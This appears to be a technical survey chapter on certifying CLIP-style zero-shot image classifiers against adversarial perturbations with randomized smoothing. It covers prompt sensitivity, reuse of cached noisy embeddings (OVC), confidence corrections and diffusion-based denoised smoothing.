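When neither list contains the other, there is no rule for the direction of the change. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine CLIP-type models for medical images by matching the same microscope slides to different lists of candidate diagnoses. On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides, the hardest list for most models contained general terms such as "high-grade malignancy". With that list, the model PLIP ranked the right term first for 0.5% of slides, compared with 5% for random guessing. With a list half as long, which mixed diagnoses from different organs,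 PLIP reached 42.1%. Halving the list only about doubles the chance of a correct guess, so wording must explain much of the difference.

The absolute figures are optimistic. Each slide consists of many image patches, and the main results use whichever of five ways of combining them scored best on the test labels for each model, dataset and list.

### Similar templates, different votes

Rewording a template can change p_A, and therefore the certificate, even when the text embeddings stay nearly the same. Nirala and colleagues tested this with CLIP's 80 ImageNet templates. For each template, they joined the text embeddings of all 1,000 classes into one long vector, and they measured how similar two templates were by the cosine similarity of their vectors. They then compared p_A for the same image under different templates, using CLIP's RN50 encoder and σ = 0.25. Even for pairs with a similarity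 above 0.98, p_A varied widely, differing by more than one percentage point for most images.

This is less surprising when the similarity is converted to a distance. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, which is 0.2 for s = 0.98. The similarity of the joined vectors is the average over the 1,000 classes, so a value of 0.98 means that the text embeddings have moved by a root-mean-square distance of 0.2. Some may have moved much further. For example, the average would still be 0.98 if 980 embeddings had not moved and the other 20 had turned by a right angle.

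A movement of 0.2 is large compared with CLIP's margins. In the worked example, "cat" led "dog" by 0.024. OpenAI's released models multiply the inner products by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so with two classes, a margin of 0.046 is enough to give the leading class a probability of 99%.

Much of the movement may be harmless, however. If the text embedding of class c moves by d_c, its margin over c′ changes by

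z · (d_c − d_c′).

A shift that is the same for every class cancels out, so only differences between the prompts' movements can affect the answer. Changing "a photo of" to "a picture of" probably moves all the prompts in much the same direction. The direction of the differences matters too. RN50's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so moving a prompt's embedding by 0.2 in a random direction changes its inner product with a given image by only about 0.006. If two prompts move independently, the margin between them typically changes by about 0.009. This is far below the worst case of 0.4, but it is more than a third of the lead of "cat" over "dog", and in ImageNet the top class has 999 rivals.

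Small changes in the margin can change p_A a lot because many noisy copies lie near a boundary. Suppose that the margin of "cat" over its only serious rival is normally distributed across the noisy copies, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.02. "Cat" then gets 84% of the votes, and at σ = 0.25 its radius is 0.25, ignoring sampling error. A template that lowers every margin by 0.01 reduces the share to 69% and the radius to 0.125, while one that raises every margin by 0.01 increases them to 93% and 0.375.

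Agreement between templates also varies by image. Nirala and colleagues set aside ten of the 80 templates as new and compared their predictions with those of the other 70 on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. For about 30% of the images, at least one of the 70 templates disagreed with the new template on fewer than 1% of the copies. For one image all the templates agreed on every copy, while for many others agreement fell off quickly. The similarity of two prompt sets is therefore a poor guide to whether a certificate carries over, because it doesn't account for the particular image.

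### How sensitive are the answers to rewording?

More recent tests indicate how much wording matters, although they measure accuracy or search results on clean images rather than certified radii. Cheng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on classification. They wrote nine alternative descriptions for every diagnosis, five of them paraphrases and four that differed in length and style, and six pathologists checked the texts. On CAMELYON17, a four-class task, the model CONCH classified 62.9% of the slides correctly with the benchmark's standard prompts, but averaged 32.3% with one of the nine alternatives picked at random. KEEP, one of the steadier models, fell from 60.5% to 41.7%. These figures again use the most favourable way of combining patches, but the instability remained when all patches counted equally.

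Averaging the text embeddings of several wordings, a common remedy, helped some models and harmed others. On the same task, averaging all nine wordings raised MUSK from 27% to about 60% and lowered PathGen-CLIP from 30% to about 8%.

*Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports an extreme case. It introduces a CLIP variant with embeddings in hyperbolic space and compares short templates such as "flowers : ..." with the usual photo template on datasets of dishes, birds and flowers. In one comparison, switching from a short template to the photo template raised accuracy from 3.26% to 42.11%. The paper suggests that training on longer phrases may have made the text encoder worse at handling short prompts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary CLIP.

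Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, compared the top 100 images that CLIP retrieved for a caption and for a paraphrase of it. The two lists shared 89% of their images when the paraphrase changed "an image of" to "a picture of", 79% when it dropped the prefix, and 64% when a language model reworded the whole caption. They also report almost no correlation between the complete rankings, which is hard to reconcile with such a large overlap in the top 100, so the overlap is the safer figure to use.

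A new prefix can change search results without changing classification, because a search ranks images for a given text, while a classifier ranks texts for a given image. If the prefix shifts every text embedding by the same vector s, each image's search score changes by z · s, which differs between images and can reorder them. For any one image, however, every class score changes by the same amount, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The 89% overlap may therefore overstate the effect of a new prefix on classification.

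A small edit can change what a prompt means. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a character-level attack changed "grizzly bear" in a caption to "grizzly beer". Counting edited characters does not replace checking that the prompt keeps its meaning or measuring how far its embedding has moved.

Changing the order of the classes has no effect on CLIP, because the largest inner product is the same in any order. Order can affect models that read a question and write an answer. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, asked MedGemma, a medical model of that kind, whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia. It was right on 56% of them when "Pneumonia" was option A and on 75% when the options were reversed.

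### One radius for every nearby rewording

Nirala and colleagues prove that if a new prompt set changes the vote on at most a fraction ζ of the noisy copies, the original winning class keeps a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ), provided that p_A − ζ exceeds one half. With ζ = 0.01, the radius of 0.406 in the earlier example becomes 0.384. This result covers one new prompt set at a time, and each set requires its own estimate of ζ. The smoothing theorem also yields a guarantee for all nearby rewordings at once.

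Suppose a rewording moves no text embedding by more than η. Because z has unit length, the score of "cat" falls by at most η and the score of a rival rises by at most η, so the margin shrinks by at most 2η. A noisy copy on which "cat" leads every rival by more than 2η is therefore still classified as "cat" under every such rewording. CERTIFY needs only one change to give a certificate that covers these rewordings. In the second batch, it counts only the copies on which the candidate leads every rival by more than 2η. If the lower bound q on their share exceeds one half, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q).

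The test of whether the candidate leads by more than 2η is itself a two-class classifier, so the smoothing theorem applies to it. For every perturbation δ with an l2 norm below the radius, more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ still pass the test. Each copy that passes votes for the candidate under every allowed rewording, so the candidate keeps its majority. The proof needs only one count and one error probability α to cover infinitely many prompt sets. It also covers an attacker who perturbs the image first and then picks the wording.

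The table shows the effect on an image whose margins over the nearest rival have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.03 across its noisy copies. The calculation again assumes normally distributed margins, σ = 0.25 and no sampling error. The second column gives the lowest cosine similarity the guarantee allows between an old and a new prompt.

| η | Cosine similarity | Copies counted | Radius |
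|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.99999 | 95.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 90.9% | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | 74.8% | 0.17 |
| 0.03 | 0.9996 | 50.0% | none |

For two templates with similarity 0.98, the guarantee would require margins above 0.4, which hardly any image will have. The bound assumes the worst possible movement for each copy of the image separately, although a real rewording moves each text embedding in the same direction for all copies.

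Ignoring the common shift makes the bound more useful. The proof still works if η limits only what remains of each prompt's movement after subtracting a vector s shared by all classes. If a new template moves every prompt by about 0.2, but each movement is within 0.01 of s, the copies need a lead of only 0.02.

A user who can list the wordings in advance does not need η. Counting the copies on which "cat" wins under all 80 templates gives a radius that holds for each template. A stricter count also allows each class to use a different template. It includes a copy only if the lowest of the 80 scores for "cat" exceeds every rival's score under every template. This covers all 80^1,000 ways of assigning the templates to 1,000 classes. It also covers averages of the templates' embeddings, unless the averages are then rescaled to unit length, as they are in OpenAI's usual procedure.

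Yang and colleagues prove a counterpart to the 2η bound in which the text stays fixed and the image embedding moves by at most a distance r. The margin between c and c′ then changes by at most r‖u_c − u_c′‖, which is 0.63r for two class prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Moving the two prompt embeddings independently by the same distance could change the margin by up to 2r, about three times as much.

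### Confidence over many prompt sets

α bounds the chance of error for each certificate separately, so a user who certifies an image under 1,000 prompt sets with α = 0.001 each may get one wrong certificate on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 certificates hold could be as low as 0.999^1,000, or 37%.

The union bound solves this problem. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their individual chances, even if the errors are dependent. The prompt sets can therefore share the same noisy copies. With α = 0.000001 for each of the 1,000 certificates, all of them hold simultaneously with at least 99.9% confidence. The table gives the radii at σ = 0.25 for 100,000 noisy copies.

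| Votes for the winner | One prompt set, α = 0.001 | 1,000 prompt sets jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| 95,000 | 0.406 | 0.403 |
| 99,000 | 0.573 | 0.568 |
| 100,000 | 0.953 | 0.909 |

The loss is about 1% or less except near the ceiling, where it reaches 5%. It grows so slowly with the number of prompt sets that a million of them would only reduce the radius in the second row to 0.401.

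This calculation requires the user to fix the prompt sets before seeing any votes. But people often try a wording, look at the result and try another. If they do this on the same noisy copies and keep the wording with the largest radius, that radius may be large only by chance. Dividing α by the number of wordings they tried is not enough, because different votes would have led them to try different wordings. The simplest remedy is to draw fresh noisy copies once the prompts are final and repeat the full certification.

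The alternative is a bound that holds for every prompt the user could have written. If all classes share one template, this reduces the radius only slightly. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which are words and word fragments, so there are roughly 10^48 possible templates with up to ten tokens around the class name. A union bound over all of them requires setting α to 10^−51. With 95,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is then 0.939 and the radius is 0.387, compared with 0.406 for a single template fixed in advance. The user can try any of these templates and keep the best without invalidating the certificate. If ten classes each have a freely worded prompt of up to ten tokens, there are about 10^470 prompt sets and the radius is 0.34. With 1,000 such classes, the lower bound falls below one half and nothing can be certified.

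When an optimiser adjusts the prompt vectors continuously, as in prompt learning, the correction can't be based on the number of possible texts. A standard bound by Vapnik holds for all flat boundaries through the origin at once, but even for two classes, with 512-dimensional embeddings and 100,000 noisy copies, it lowers the observed share by 19 percentage points. For example, a share of 95% becomes 76%, which reduces the radius from 0.406 to 0.18. If prompts were tuned on the copies used to certify them, it is better to use fresh noisy copies for certification. Prompts learned beforehand on other images need no correction.

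## Reusing noisy image embeddings to certify new prompts quickly

Nirala and colleagues needed 67 seconds to certify one image, and almost all of that time went into passing noisy copies through CLIP's image encoder. Their framework, Open Vocabulary Certification (OVC), avoids repeating that work when the prompts change. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at an IEEE security conference in 2024. OVC builds on a technique for certifying compressed networks. Of its three methods, Modified-IRS reuses old votes, cached OVC reuses the embeddings of the noisy copies, and MVN-OVC reuses only a statistical summary of those embeddings.

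### Certifying a slightly altered network

Engineers often compress a trained network before deploying it, by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or deleting the smallest weights (pruning). The compressed network is a new classifier, so the original's certificates do not cover it. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) introduced IRS, a method for deriving new certificates from the old ones.

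Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that the two networks give different classes to the same noisy copy of an image. At worst, every disagreement takes a vote from the winning class, so the altered network has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ), the same bound given earlier for a new prompt set. It is enough to measure the disagreement around the clean image, because the smoothing theorem already accounts for perturbations of the image.

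The method needs fewer samples because it estimates the probability of a rare event. According to Ugare and colleagues, estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples when the probability is near 0.5, but only 41,500 when it is near 0.05. Two similar networks rarely disagree, so a small sample gives a tight bound on ζ.

For each image, IRS stores the original network's predictions, its winning class, the lower bound on p_A, and the random seeds, so that the same noise can be reproduced later. The altered network then classifies some of the same noisy copies, and ζ is a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on how often the two networks disagree. If the bound on p_A fails with probability at most α and the bound on ζ with probability at most α_ζ, then by the union bound both hold with confidence at least 1 − α − α_ζ, even though the two estimates share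 the same noise.

When p_A is very close to 1, estimating it directly is as easy as estimating ζ. IRS therefore switches to an ordinary count of the altered network's votes when p_A is above a threshold, which Ugare and colleagues set at 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet.

IRS's best result was on a quantized ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, where it took 0.71 hours to reach an average certified radius that took 2.91 hours when certifying from scratch. On ImageNet, the same comparison gave speedups of 1.24 and 1.33 times. Heavy pruning makes a network's predictions differ more often from the original's, and after pruning the smallest 20% of an ImageNet network's weights, IRS was sometimes slower than certifying from scratch.

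With 1,000 noisy copies per image, the average bound on ζ for 8-bit quantization was 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet. The true disagreement rates were probably well below 1%, because 1,000 copies can't give a bound below about 0.5% at 99% confidence, even with no disagreements. Changing the prompts causes more disagreement than quantization did.

### Looking for a known template that votes alike

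A new template alters the classifier only slightly, but even templates with nearly identical text embeddings can produce votes that differ too much for IRS to apply directly. Modified-IRS therefore ignores text similarity and searches, separately for each image, for a known template whose votes resemble the new one's.

Nirala and colleagues first certified each ImageNet test image under 70 of CLIP's 80 templates, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image and the same random seeds throughout. A new template then goes through four steps.

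1. CLIP classifies 10,000 of the same noisy copies with the new template.
2. The algorithm compares these predictions with the stored ones and picks the known template with the fewest disagreements.
3. If even that template disagrees on more than 1% of the copies, the algorithm runs CERTIFY from scratch with 100,000 copies.
4. Otherwise it computes ζ from the number of disagreements, subtracts it from the stored lower bound on p_A, and returns the known template's winning class with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). It abstains if p_A − ζ is one half or less.

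Suppose "cat" won 95% of the 100,000 votes under the closest known template, and the new and known templates give different predictions on 50 of the 10,000 copies (0.5%). With α_ζ = 0.001, the upper bound ζ on the rate of disagreement is 0.0076. Subtracting ζ from the stored lower bound on p_A, 0.9478, gives a lower bound of 0.9402 for the new template. At σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.389, compared with 0.406 for the known template. The radius would be 0.404 with no disagreements and 0.377 with 100, the most the algorithm accepts.

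With the RN50 encoder at σ = 0.25, the search succeeded for the roughly 30% of ImageNet images mentioned earlier. The table gives the average speedup over certification from scratch.

| Encoder | Dataset | σ = 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | ImageNet | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| CLIP RN50 | CIFAR-10 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2.18 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
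| CLIP ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.08 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B-32 | ImageNet | 2.49 | 1.89 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B-32 | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 2.04 | 1.36 | 1.07 |

A simple model based on the number of copies used reproduces these figures. A successful search uses 10,000 copies, or 0.1 of the full number, and a failed one uses 110,000, or 1.1. If the search succeeds for a share q of the images, the speedup is 1/(1.1 − q). The reported speedup of 1.32 corresponds to q = 34%, the best of 3.27 to 79%, and the worst of 0.94 to 4%.

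The speedups shrink as the noise grows, whereas those of the original IRS grew. Ugare and colleagues used networks trained on images with the same noise, and the predictions of these networks continued to match those of their compressed versions. CLIP was not trained on such noise, so heavy noise spreads its predictions across classes, and it becomes hard to find a template whose predictions match those of the new one.

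A simpler shortcut is to count the new template's votes directly on the 10,000 noisy copies from the first step. If "cat" wins 95% of them, this count alone gives a radius of 0.396 at the same total error probability of 0.002. Modified-IRS gives 0.389, and would do better than the direct count only if fewer than about 25 copies disagreed. Modified-IRS helps more when the vote is close. For example, with 60% of the votes and no disagreements, its radius is about 10% larger than the direct count's. But the direct count needs no similar template, so it would cut the number of noisy copies tenfold for every image. It also does slightly better when the vote is unanimous, a case the original IRS handles with a switch that Modified-IRS lacks.

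Modified-IRS compares predicted labels, so the known and new prompt sets must use the same list of classes. It can help with a new template for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes but not with a new list of roof damage types.

### Does picking the closest template bias the bound?

Modified-IRS picks the known template with the fewest disagreements, then bounds its disagreement rate on the same 10,000 copies. The algorithm sets the bound's confidence at 1 − α_ζ, as if the template had been fixed in advance. Nirala and colleagues do not discuss the effect of choosing the template from the same copies. The analysis below is an inference from their algorithm, and no published work appears to have tested it.

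A correction is necessary for the stated confidence to hold. The template with the fewest disagreements may have a low count partly by chance, which makes ζ too small. In the extreme case, all 70 templates have the same true disagreement rate and their counts vary independently. The bound for the chosen template then fails whenever any of the 70 bounds fails, which can happen with probability 1 − 0.999^70, or almost 7%, instead of 0.1%. In practice the templates share their noise, so their counts tend to move together and the problem is smaller.

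The original IRS avoids this because its only original network is fixed before the comparison. Its confidence theorem allows the same noise for p_A and ζ, but does not cover using that noise to choose among 70 candidates.

Dividing α_ζ by 70 fixes this, because all 70 bounds on ζ then hold at once, whichever one is chosen. The 10,000 copies are also among the 100,000 used to compute the stored bounds on p_A, so α must be divided by 70 too. In the worked example, ζ rises from 0.0076 to 0.0086 and the lower bound on p_A falls from 0.9478 to 0.9471, so the radius shrinks only slightly, from 0.389 to 0.385. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this method, the Bonferroni correction, as standard for bounding the votes of several classes at once.

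Alternatively, the algorithm could choose the template using 5,000 copies, bound ζ using the other 5,000, and exclude the first 5,000 when computing p_A. With 25 disagreements in the second 5,000, the radius is about 0.386.

The choice between reuse and a fresh certification also depends on the votes, so in the worst case the error probabilities of both routes add up, doubling the total. Halving α and α_ζ corrects this, with a similarly small drawback.

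The gap concerns the stated confidence and does not imply that the published radii are wrong. A failed bound on ζ seldom produces a false certificate, because the method assumes that every disagreement removes a vote from the winning class, which is rarely true.

### Storing the noisy embeddings

Cached OVC doesn't need to search for a similar template. Changing the prompts changes the text embeddings but not the embeddings of an image's noisy copies, so the system stores all 100,000 noisy image embeddings the first time it certifies an image. For each later prompt set, it proceeds as follows.

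1. The text encoder computes one text embedding per class.
2. The system loads the stored image embeddings and computes their inner products with all the text embeddings.
3. It counts the votes and computes the radius as in CERTIFY.

CERTIFY would have counted these same votes with the same noise, so the certificate is the same. We don't need to subtract ζ or use a fallback.

With RN50, the time per image fell from 67 seconds to 1.44. Each of its embeddings has 1,024 numbers, and the reported storage implies two bytes per number:

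100,000 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 204.8 MB per image.

The cache for the 500 test images therefore needs about 100 GB for each noise level σ, because each level requires its own noisy copies.

Reading the file takes most of the 1.44 seconds. Nirala and colleagues kept the embeddings on an external hard drive, and 204.8 MB in 1.4 seconds is about 146 MB per second, an ordinary speed for such a drive. Scoring against 1,000 classes takes about 10^11 multiplications, which a graphics card can do in a small fraction of a second. A solid-state drive that reads 2 GB per second would load the file in about 0.1 seconds, so the reported 46-fold speedup depends heavily on the disk's speed.

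It also depends on the encoder. A larger encoder takes longer to process the noisy copies, but its embeddings are not necessarily longer. The table gives the reported figures for six CLIP encoders, with the storage calculated at two bytes per number.

| Encoder | Seconds for 100,000 embeddings | Storage per image | Speedup, cached OVC | Speedup, MVN-OVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 67.0 | 204.8 MB | 46 | 136 |
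| RN101 | 98.5 | 102.4 MB | 187 | 581 |
| RN50x4 | 211.5 | 128.0 MB | 341 | 884 |
| RN50x16 | 578.5 | 153.6 MB | 1,012 | 2,494 |
| ViT-B/32 | 35.0 | 102.4 MB | 70 | 217 |
| ViT-B/16 | 146.5 | 102.4 MB | 286 | 975 |

RN50, the encoder behind the headline figures, benefits least because it is fast to run and has the longest embeddings. For the other five encoders, cached OVC takes 0.5 to 0.6 seconds per prompt set, however slow the encoder is. Nirala and colleagues call the speedups approximate and conservative. They had to process RN50x16 in smaller batches, which may have slowed the baseline.

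Cached OVC works for any list of classes. For example, embeddings stored while certifying animal labels can be reused later to certify predictions about roof damage in the same pictures. The stricter counts described earlier, which cover every nearby rewording or all 80 templates at once, also need only the stored embeddings.

The earlier rules on joint confidence and tuned prompts also apply here, and the fresh noisy copies needed for a tuned prompt take the full 67 seconds. Someone who expects to tune prompts could store a second cache in advance and use it only once the wording is final.

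### Replacing the embeddings with a normal distribution

To save storage, MVN-OVC fits a multivariate normal distribution to the 100,000 embeddings and discards them. It keeps only the distribution's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For RN50, μ has 1,024 numbers and Σ has 1,024², about 1.05 million. At eight bytes per number, μ and Σ together take 8.4 MB, compared with 204.8 MB for the embeddings.

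Class scores are linear in the image embedding, so the vector of scores is also normally distributed. If the rows of the matrix P are the K text embeddings, this distribution has mean Pμ and covariance PΣPᵀ. To certify a new prompt set, the algorithm draws 100,000 score vectors from it, counts each as a vote for its highest-scoring class, and computes a radius as usual. For RN50, this was about 137 times as fast as running the encoder again.

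With only two classes, the method reduces to a formula. Let m be the mean of the winner's margin over its rival across the noisy copies, and s its standard deviation. The winner's share of the votes is Φ(m/s), so the radius, ignoring sampling error, is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(Φ(m/s)) = σ m/s.

MVN-OVC is a heuristic because nothing guarantees that the embeddings follow a normal distribution. Nirala and colleagues found that its radii were close to the certified ones but sometimes exceeded them, mainly when the radius was large. A large radius depends on the rare noisy copies that the winner loses, and a mean and covariance give little information about those. If the winner loses one copy in 1,000 but the fitted distribution predicts one in 10,000, the estimated vote share is off by less than 0.1 percentage points, yet at σ = 0.25 the estimated radius is 0.93 instead of 0.77. At a vote share of 95%, an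 error of the same size would change the radius by only about 0.002.

Nirala and colleagues could not find a workable analytical bound on the error, so they multiply the lower bound on p_A by 0.99 before computing the radius. This removed all or nearly all of the overshoot on the test images. In their results they describe radii that do not exceed the certified ones, but in their introduction they write that this holds "almost always". They checked RN50, ViT-B/32 and OpenCLIP at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.50. Even if none of 500 images had overshot, the overshoot rate on similar images with the same prompt could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. The rate might differ for other kinds of images or prompts.

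The reduction also lowers the maximum radius from 3.81σ with the full count to 2.32σ, because even a unanimous vote now gives a p_A of just under 0.99.

Keeping fewer embeddings would save as much storage as keeping only a fitted distribution, and would preserve the proof. At two bytes per number, the embeddings of 4,100 noisy copies take up 8.4 MB. The table compares radii at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, assuming that the fitted distribution exactly reproduces the winning class's share of the votes.

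| Winner's share of the votes | 100,000 embeddings (204.8 MB) | MVN-OVC with the 1% reduction (8.4 MB) | 4,100 embeddings (8.4 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.207 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| 95% | 0.406 | 0.385 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.573 | 0.509 | 0.537 |
| 100% | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.733 |

The small cache gives valid certificates, with about the same radius as MVN-OVC when the vote is moderately clear and a larger one when it is very clear. MVN-OVC has a slight advantage only when the vote is closer. Storing its covariance matrix more compactly would reduce its size to about 2.1 MB, since the matrix is symmetric and four bytes per number would probably be enough. But few users are likely to need to save those last megabytes so much that they would give up the guarantee of valid certificates.

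### When the reuse pays off

Nirala and colleagues state that OVC saves no time on a new image, because the encoder must still process all the noisy copies once, as in ordinary smoothing. For the same image, OVC saves time from the second prompt set onward. With RN50, certifying an image under m prompt sets takes 67m seconds from scratch and 67 + 1.44(m − 1) seconds with the cache.

| Prompt sets per image | From scratch | With cached embeddings | Overall speedup |
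|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 s | 67 s | 1.0 |
| 2 | 134 s | 68 s | 2.0 |
| 10 | 11 min | 80 s | 8.4 |
| 100 | 1.9 h | 3.5 min | 32 |

Reusing embeddings works well for comparing templates on a fixed test set. Certifying 500 images under all 80 ImageNet templates at one noise level would take about 31 days from scratch on the hardware that Nirala and colleagues used. With cached embeddings, it would take about 25 hours, including nine to compute the embeddings.

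The method also suits archives, such as collections of satellite pictures or medical scans that analysts occasionally search with new categories. The certificate is useful even if an attacker altered a picture before it entered the archive. If the certificate guarantees the same answer within a radius R of the stored picture, and the original lies within that distance, the original would get the same answer.

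Reusing embeddings does not help a camera that classifies each new frame with a fixed list of prompts. The cache for a clean image also cannot be used to classify a perturbed version of it, because the perturbed version has different embeddings. The system has to repeat the vote with new noisy copies, although it needs far fewer of them for a vote without a certificate.

### Work since the 2024 publication

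Few researchers have followed up on certification for CLIP-type models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives only two examples, OVC and a method for medical models, both from 2024. Recent work has either extended certification to other models and attacks or reduced the computation needed for smoothing in general.

The cache works because CLIP encodes images and text separately and combines them only in the final inner product. In a model that reads an image and a question together and writes an answer, the language model has to process every noisy copy again for each new question. Storing the image features would save only the vision part of the computation. Seferis and colleagues extended smoothing to such models by sorting their answers into a few categories, such as harmful or harmless, and certifying the category.

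Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, object that earlier work, including OVC, treats vision-language models as if they were vision models. Their certificate covers an attacker who changes a limited number of words and perturbs the image at the same time. They prove that separate certificates for text and image do not, in general, combine into a joint one. Their main application is a safety filter for cases where text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together. OVC gives no protection against joint attacks on text and image because it assumes that the user wrote the prompts and that nobody tampered with them.

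*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible replacement for the unproven 1% reduction in MVN-OVC. It trains a network to predict the result of the noisy vote from the clean image alone, then subtracts an offset δ from the predicted p_A. To find δ, it runs the full vote on a separate set of calibration images and records how far each predicted p_A exceeds the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. It sets δ so that all but a small share γ of these excesses lie below it. For a new image from the same source, the prediction minus δ is a lower bound on p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the error probability of the Clopper–Pearson bounds.

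The same calibration could set the reduction for MVN-OVC, with the fitted normal distribution replacing the trained network. With γ = 0.001, it would need at least 999 calibration images with full caches, and reading them for one new prompt set would take about 24 minutes at 1.44 seconds each. The guarantee would also be weaker than in ordinary smoothing. The α in CERTIFY limits the chance of error for each image, whereas this guarantee is an average over images from the same source, so it does not hold for images that an attacker has selected. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) accepts this kind of averaged guarantee in order to run smoothing less often.

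RRISE is poorly suited to changing prompts because each new set of prompts would change the vote it has to predict, and so require new training. Park and colleagues report that a single pass through the network gives certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, but it takes about 100,000 queries to make up for the computation used to prepare the training data.

A faster way to compute the first certificate would remove OVC's main limitation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network near the image by a linear function, so normally distributed noise remains normally distributed after passing through it. The paper reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. Applied to CLIP's image encoder, the same approximation could supply the mean and covariance for MVN-OVC without 100,000 passes,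 though it would add an error of its own. The reported accuracies also call for caution, because on CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, the method's certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 3 is 76.1%, while the sampling-based methods it is compared with reach at most 10.2%. Sampling error is far too small to explain that gap, so the gap must come from a different base classifier or from the approximation.

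## Removing the noise before CLIP sees the image

Caching embeddings reduces the compute needed for new certificates but does not increase their certified radii, because CLIP still misclassifies many of the noisy copies. Denoised smoothing puts a denoising network in front of the classifier to remove most of the noise.

### Denoise, then classify

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, proposed the base classifier

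f(x + ε) = h(denoise(x + ε)),

where h is any existing classifier, such as CLIP with a fixed prompt set, and ε is the smoothing noise. CERTIFY then counts votes exactly as before.

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate is valid regardless of the denoiser's quality. A poor denoiser only lowers certified accuracy, either by reducing p_A, and therefore the radius, or by changing the image into one of another class.

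The proof requires the denoiser to use only the noisy copy of the image. If the denoiser also received the image before noise was added, an attacker who changed that image would also change the base classifier f, but the theorem compares the votes of one fixed f. For the same reason, the denoiser cannot use CLIP's prediction for the image without added noise as a hint.

Salman and colleagues' denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the defender chooses. It does not have to remove the attacker's perturbation. Salman and colleagues point out that stronger attacks soon broke earlier defences that tried to do so.

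### From trained denoisers to diffusion models

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. They first trained each one to reproduce the clean image, then fine-tuned it so that the classifier gave the denoised image the same class as the clean one. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one, compared with 49% for the network that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. Training the denoiser against substitute classifiers, without access to the ResNet's weights, still gave 31%. They could therefore add certificates to commercial image-recognition services whose models they could not inspect.

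Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. During training, such a model sees mixtures of a clean image x and random noise,

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

and learns to predict the noise. The timestep t sets the mixture, and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. Smoothing produces x + ε instead, with standard deviation σ. Multiplying this by √α_t gives a mixture of the same form, provided that

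σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The defender looks up the timestep that satisfies this equation and runs the diffusion model at that timestep. Diffusion models usually represent brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the 0–1 scale, so σ doubles. A σ of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale becomes 0.5 in the equation, which gives α_t = 0.8 and a scaling factor of 0.894.

Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with a large classifier, both downloaded ready-made, and certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. Part of the gain came from the stronger classifier. But on CIFAR-10, their method still certified 55.7% of images at the same radius with a classifier trained only on that dataset, compared with 41% for Salman and colleagues' method.

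Diffusion models normally generate an image over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues used a single step. The usual procedure injects fresh noise at each step and adds sharp details that may belong to another class, which they call hallucination. A single step gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original. *DiffSmooth* (2023) supports this choice by proving that the single step approximates the mean of the images the full process would generate. A deterministic multi-step sampler did better than one step, raising one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.00. However, it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

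Heavy noise remains a problem even with one step. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

### A denoiser for images of any kind

When noise hides part of an image, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet fills it in with whatever is likely in ImageNet photographs. That may work for a picture of a dog but not for a satellite image or a picture of a skin lesion. Someone who writes a new list of prompts could train another diffusion model, but would need a large collection of suitable images, which zero-shot classification is meant to make unnecessary.

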